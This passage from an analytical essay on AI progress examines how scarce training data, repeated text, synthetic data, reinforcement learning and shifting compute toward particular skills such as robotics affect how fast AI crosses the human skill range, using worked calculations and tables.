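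When compute grew slowly, AI usually crossed the human skill range slowly too, but not always. The time it took also depended on how wide the range was, whether researchers had a method that could use more compute, and whether someone was willing to pay for a sudden increase in compute. Individuals, pairs or university groups wrote most Go programs before AlphaGo, so a shortage of researchers and money may have slowed Go as much as the hardware did.

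## Scarce data and the skills AI has yet to learn

Shortages of electricity, chips and money slow the growth of training compute, which lowers the growth factor g in the formula W / log10(g). When data is scarce, compute can keep growing, but each FLOP improves AI less, which raises the width W. A given increase in W adds more years when compute is growing slowly.

### How much text a large run needs

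Language models learn mostly from text, which developers split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the model's adjustable internal numbers. Each compute budget has a best ratio of tokens to parameters. A 2022 study of the Chinchilla model put this ratio at about 20, and Meta measured 40 for the largest Llama 3.

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov adjusted this for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Sparse models get better results from the same compute, but they need more text. If a model uses one in 32 of its parameters at a time, the best ratio is about six times higher, or 240 tokens per parameter in use. For a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, the size he thought possible in 2028 or 2029, that gives

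6 × N × 240N = 5 × 10^28, so N ≈ 5.9 trillion parameters

tokens = 240 × 5.9 trillion ≈ 1,400 trillion

The largest datasets that developers had disclosed were 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. A company would need less text if it built a denser model, but it would give up the efficiency of sparse models. At 40 tokens per parameter, the same run needs about 580 trillion tokens.

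The amount of text that exists is uncertain. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens after removing duplicates. Counting only collections already compiled lowers the figure to 100 trillion, and including private text raises it to 3,000 trillion. A year later Epoch AI put public human-written text at 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens and thought frontier runs could use all of it before 2030. Much of this text is low quality. Filtering for FineWeb, a public dataset, removed about 85% of the starting text. The same filter would leave 75 trillion of the 500 trillion tokens, and Nesov's run would have to go through those about 19 times.

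Slower compute growth eases the data shortage only a little. The optimal number of training tokens rises with the square root of compute, so it grows 2.1-fold a year if compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and 1.4-fold a year if compute doubles every year. Web text grows by only about 3% a year, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that images and video could add roughly another 400 trillion tokens. It is unclear whether this data would help much with non-visual skills.

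### What repeated text is worth

Nesov relied on a 2023 study which found that going through the same text up to about five times was nearly as good as having five times as much text, with some benefit up to 15. Later work is less encouraging about heavy repetition. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, point out that the 2023 formula lets repeated text become worthless but never harmful. In practice a model eventually starts to memorize its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. In the simplest version of their own formula, prediction error rises by an amount proportional to

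extra passes × parameters / unique tokens

so the same repetition hurts a bigger model more. They tested the advice that follows from a fuller version of this formula. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, a model with 2.2 billion parameters that saw the text three times clearly beat one with 700 million parameters that saw it ten times.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly, by comparing each repeated run with runs on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 87 to 102% of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after

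2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24 passes

That is about five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and ten passes at 240. Nesov guessed that 100 trillion tokens repeated 14 times "might somewhat work", which seems about right on this evidence. But the models in the experiments had at most 2 billion parameters, thousands of times fewer than the model Nesov had in mind.

One reader of Nesov's post worried that very large datasets already contain so many near-duplicates that repeating the data would be almost useless. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) provides evidence against this, from theory about a much simpler kind of model and from experiments with language models.

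To see how repetition changes the width, suppose that the model that matched the average human at some skill trained once on 50 trillion tokens, and that W is 2 when text is plentiful. A hundred times the compute means ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, so matching the top expert takes 500 trillion tokens. Now suppose only 100 trillion good ones exist, and a repeated token is worth 27% of a fresh one. The run then needs T trillion tokens in total, where

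100 + 0.27 × (T − 100) = 500, so T ≈ 1,580

This is about 16 passes through the text and 3.16 times as many tokens as before. With the same number of parameters, it also takes 3.16 times the compute, or half an order of magnitude more. W rises from 2 to 2.5.

| Growth factor | Crossing time, W = 2 (years) | Crossing time, W = 2.5 (years) | Added by scarce data (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
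| 2 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| 1.55 | 10.5 | 13.1 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 13.7 | 17.1 | 3.4 |

The 27% is pessimistic. If repeated tokens kept half their value, the width would rise only to about 2.26. But the true penalty could also be much worse. Chai and Xiong predict that, on a fixed set of text, the best possible model stops improving after five or six passes and gets worse with more compute. If expert performance lay beyond that point, the skill would have no finite width, and AI would need new data or methods to reach expert level.

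New methods look promising. Strong weight decay, which keeps parameters small during training, reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70% in the experiments by Lovelace and colleagues. Kim and colleagues studied how to get the best performance from only 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. They used up to 30 times the usual weight decay and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that this approach needs about a fifth as much data to match the best standard one. A saving of that size would close the gap in the example above, though it would take more compute. They expect the saving to persist with more data, but 100 trillion tokens is 500,000 times as much as they used in their main experiments.

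### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Companies can also have models write new training text. In 2024 Epoch AI guessed that producing good enough text would take about as much compute as training on it, which would double the compute needed for a run. That would add 0.3 orders of magnitude to the width if only the expert-level model needed synthetic text, but the width would stay the same if the average-level model needed it too, because both ends would move.

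The experiments so far are encouraging but don't settle the question for frontier models. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes a small model trained on 200 million tokens of real text. Adding rewritten versions of that text lowered the model's prediction error on real web pages and raised its average accuracy on other tests by up to 9%. But the rewriting was done by Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model trained on far more text. A company training the best model in the world has no better model to do the rewriting. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports gains from rewriting web pages at the scale of trillions of tokens, but warns that there is "no silver bullet".

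Reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, removes most of the need for human text because the model learns from its own attempts at problems with checkable answers. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek's R1 generated trillions of tokens of attempts from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems.

In early 2025 Nesov saw no public evidence that this method scaled usefully beyond a modest amount of training, and he suspected that it mostly brought out abilities the model already had.

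The doubt about scaling is out of date. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted an S-shaped curve to the first half of a long training run, and the curve correctly predicted performance up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Every method eventually levelled off, some at much higher performance than others. Companies have scaled reinforcement learning much further. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, so 18 months of improvement came from later training alone. Nesov had thought that o1 and o3 probably started from different base models, which would have meant that reinforcement learning accounted for less of the improvement.

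His suspicion about existing abilities was partly right. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it could bring out correct moves the model had almost never chosen, though it also reinforced some wrong moves. With 16 tries at each puzzle, the larger models solved hardly any more after reinforcement learning than before it. So reinforcement learning can do more than improve existing abilities, but the evidence that it creates many new ones is still mixed.

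Text also remains important. In the chess experiments, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning helped more when the model had first trained on more games. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes the same pattern in a commercial coding model, where a better grounding in code led to better results from reinforcement learning. A shortage of text would therefore make reinforcement learning less productive too.

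Researchers disagree about how much compute reinforcement learning needs for a given gain. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* argues that it is a very inefficient way to train. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that there is little data on scaling and that efficiency has probably improved a lot since o1 and o3.

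### Skills that may be left in 2030

If growth drops at the end of 2030, a skill with a width of 2 avoids the slowdown only if AI matches the average human at it by about the end of 2027. AI is most likely to miss that date in physical work. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed the best robots available in February 2026, task by task.

| Task | What robots could do |
|---|---|
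| Pick varied items in a warehouse | In commercial use, over 99% reliable |
| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | About 95% accurate, four times slower than a worker |
| Open a lock with a key | About five times slower than a person, on locks it had probably trained on |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Position one type of plank while a person did the screwing |
| Cook a complete recipe | No attempts |

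Most adults can do all of these tasks, so robots hadn't yet entered the human range at the bottom of the table. The main obstacle was transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places without retraining. The field is moving quickly, so some of these entries may already be too pessimistic. Activant Capital reports that Generalist AI released a new robot model in April 2026 and said it had crossed a "mastery threshold". Still, AI would have to go from failing at these tasks to matching an ordinary person within about a year to meet the 2027 date.

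Long projects whose results are hard to check are another candidate, but AI is further along with them. Early in the year, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) listed multi-day projects among the things AI couldn't do independently. That is already too pessimistic for tasks with checkable answers, where METR has since measured time horizons of up to 27 hours of human work. AI's judgment was still weak in METR's and Epoch AI's tests of AI research, and judgment is harder to train. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 improved most in areas where a program could verify the answer. Choosing a research direction or running a business gives little to train on, because it takes months or years to find out whether a decision was good. In 2030, AI will probably be partway through the human range at such skills, rather than below it.

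The skills that remain in 2030 are also likely to have wider ranges than the ones AI has already crossed, partly because AI takes longer to cross wider ranges, so they make up more of the skills it is partway through at any moment. Suppose a third of all skills have a width of 1, a third 2 and a third 3, and that AI reaches the average human level in new skills at a steady rate. At 4.5-fold growth, AI takes three times as long to cross the widest ranges as the narrowest. Of the skills it is partway through at any moment, a sixth have a width of 1, a third 2 and half 3. Their average width is 2.33, compared with 2 for all skills.

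AI first learned what people had written down in huge quantities or what a computer could check. Robot training has neither advantage. Generalist AI's earlier model, GEN-0, learned from more than 270,000 hours of robots and people handling objects, ten times as much as any previous robot model. The internet holds about 10 trillion seconds of video, some 10,000 times more than GEN-0 used. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists medical data and languages other than English among the other areas where data is especially scarce.

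Skills that AI learns late can still have a narrow human range. Robots are late to match people at folding laundry because ordinary people are very good with their hands, and a professional may not be much better at it. The gap between an ordinary person and an expert is much larger in surgery.

### Moving compute to one skill

The best reason to expect faster crossings is that compute for one skill can grow much faster than total compute. If a company raises a skill's share of a fixed compute budget from 0.1% to 10%, that skill gets 100 times as much compute. If the total budget also doubles each year, the two growth factors multiply.

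| Time to raise the share from 0.1% to 10% | Yearly growth in compute for the skill | Crossing time, W = 2 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 9.3-fold | 2.1 |
| 5 years | 5.0-fold | 2.9 |
| 10 years | 3.2-fold | 4.0 |
| Share doesn't change | 2-fold | 6.6 |

Spreading the shift over five years restores the five-fold growth of the early 2020s, for that one skill.

Something like this has already happened with reinforcement learning, which developers have used mainly for mathematics and programming. Khatri and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for its initial training on text. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4. According to Digital Applied, the coding company Cursor used 20 times as much reinforcement learning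 compute for one model as for its predecessor, and this later stage took more compute than the base model's initial training. If total compute only doubled each year, a 20-fold increase would take more than four years. Progress in mathematics and programming sped up over the same period, as one would expect if moving compute works.

But companies can shift their training budgets toward reinforcement learning only once. When it already takes half of a budget, giving it the rest only doubles its share. Giving it the whole budget would probably be a mistake, since in the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, the best share for a small model rose from 5% to only 32% as the budget grew. Chips also run further below their top speed during reinforcement learning, because much of the work is generating attempts. Epoch AI assumes that they reach 5 to 20% of their top speed, compared with 15 to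 35% in initial training. For mathematics and programming, companies will probably use up most of the gain from this shift before 2030.

Robotics still has nearly all of its catching up in compute left to do. According to Epoch AI, the largest robot manipulation models typically use about 1% of the compute of frontier models. The largest in its data from 2025 took 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/360 of Grok 4's total. Catching up with Grok 4 would increase compute by 2.6 orders of magnitude, more than enough to cross a human skill range 2 orders of magnitude wide.

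So far nobody has made that shift. On Epoch AI's trend line, the training compute of robot models grew about 4.5-fold a year from 2018 to 2025, no faster than frontier compute. The reason seems to be a shortage of data. Google's PaLM-SayCan, a robot system from 2022, used as much training compute as any robot model in Epoch's dataset because it was built on the language model PaLM. Almost all of that compute went into learning text, and it didn't make robots dexterous.

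Collecting the data looks expensive but possible. If robot models need the same balance between data and parameters as language models, training with 360 times the compute would need about 19 times the data. Scaling up GEN-0's 270,000 hours by that much gives roughly 5 million hours, or about 2,600 people recording 2,000 hours each. A large AI company could afford this. Making the recordings varied enough for robots to cope with kitchens and workshops they have never seen would be much harder.

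General models might reduce the data needed. The Toyota Research Institute compared a robot model with broad initial training against models trained on one task each, in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials. Rivière and Denain report that the broadly trained model did at least as well on nearly every task. Another company, Physical Intelligence, needed less than nine hours of new data for most of the tasks in a robot contest, though its robots succeeded only about half the time. These gains came from broad training on rob tasks as well as on text and images, so they don't show that a better chatbot makes a better robot. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) argues that frontier models could eventually transform robotics, but finds that progress in frontier models and progress in robotics have been only weakly connected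 so far. Robot developers mostly use small language and vision models, which are already good enough for understanding commands.

The timing of the shift also matters, because a company may use up much of the extra compute before the crossing starts. Suppose robots need 1.5 orders of magnitude more compute to match the average person at some task, and another 2 to match the best. Catching up with Grok 4's compute would take them past the average and about halfway through the human range. If compute then doubles each year, the remaining 0.9 or 1.0 orders of magnitude would take a little over three years, about half the 6.6 years needed to cross the whole range.

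Not all skills can benefit at once, because a company that spends 10% of its budget on each skill can cover only ten, and it will choose the most profitable ones. Training one general model for many skills avoids dividing the budget, but compute for each skill then grows only as fast as compute for the whole run.
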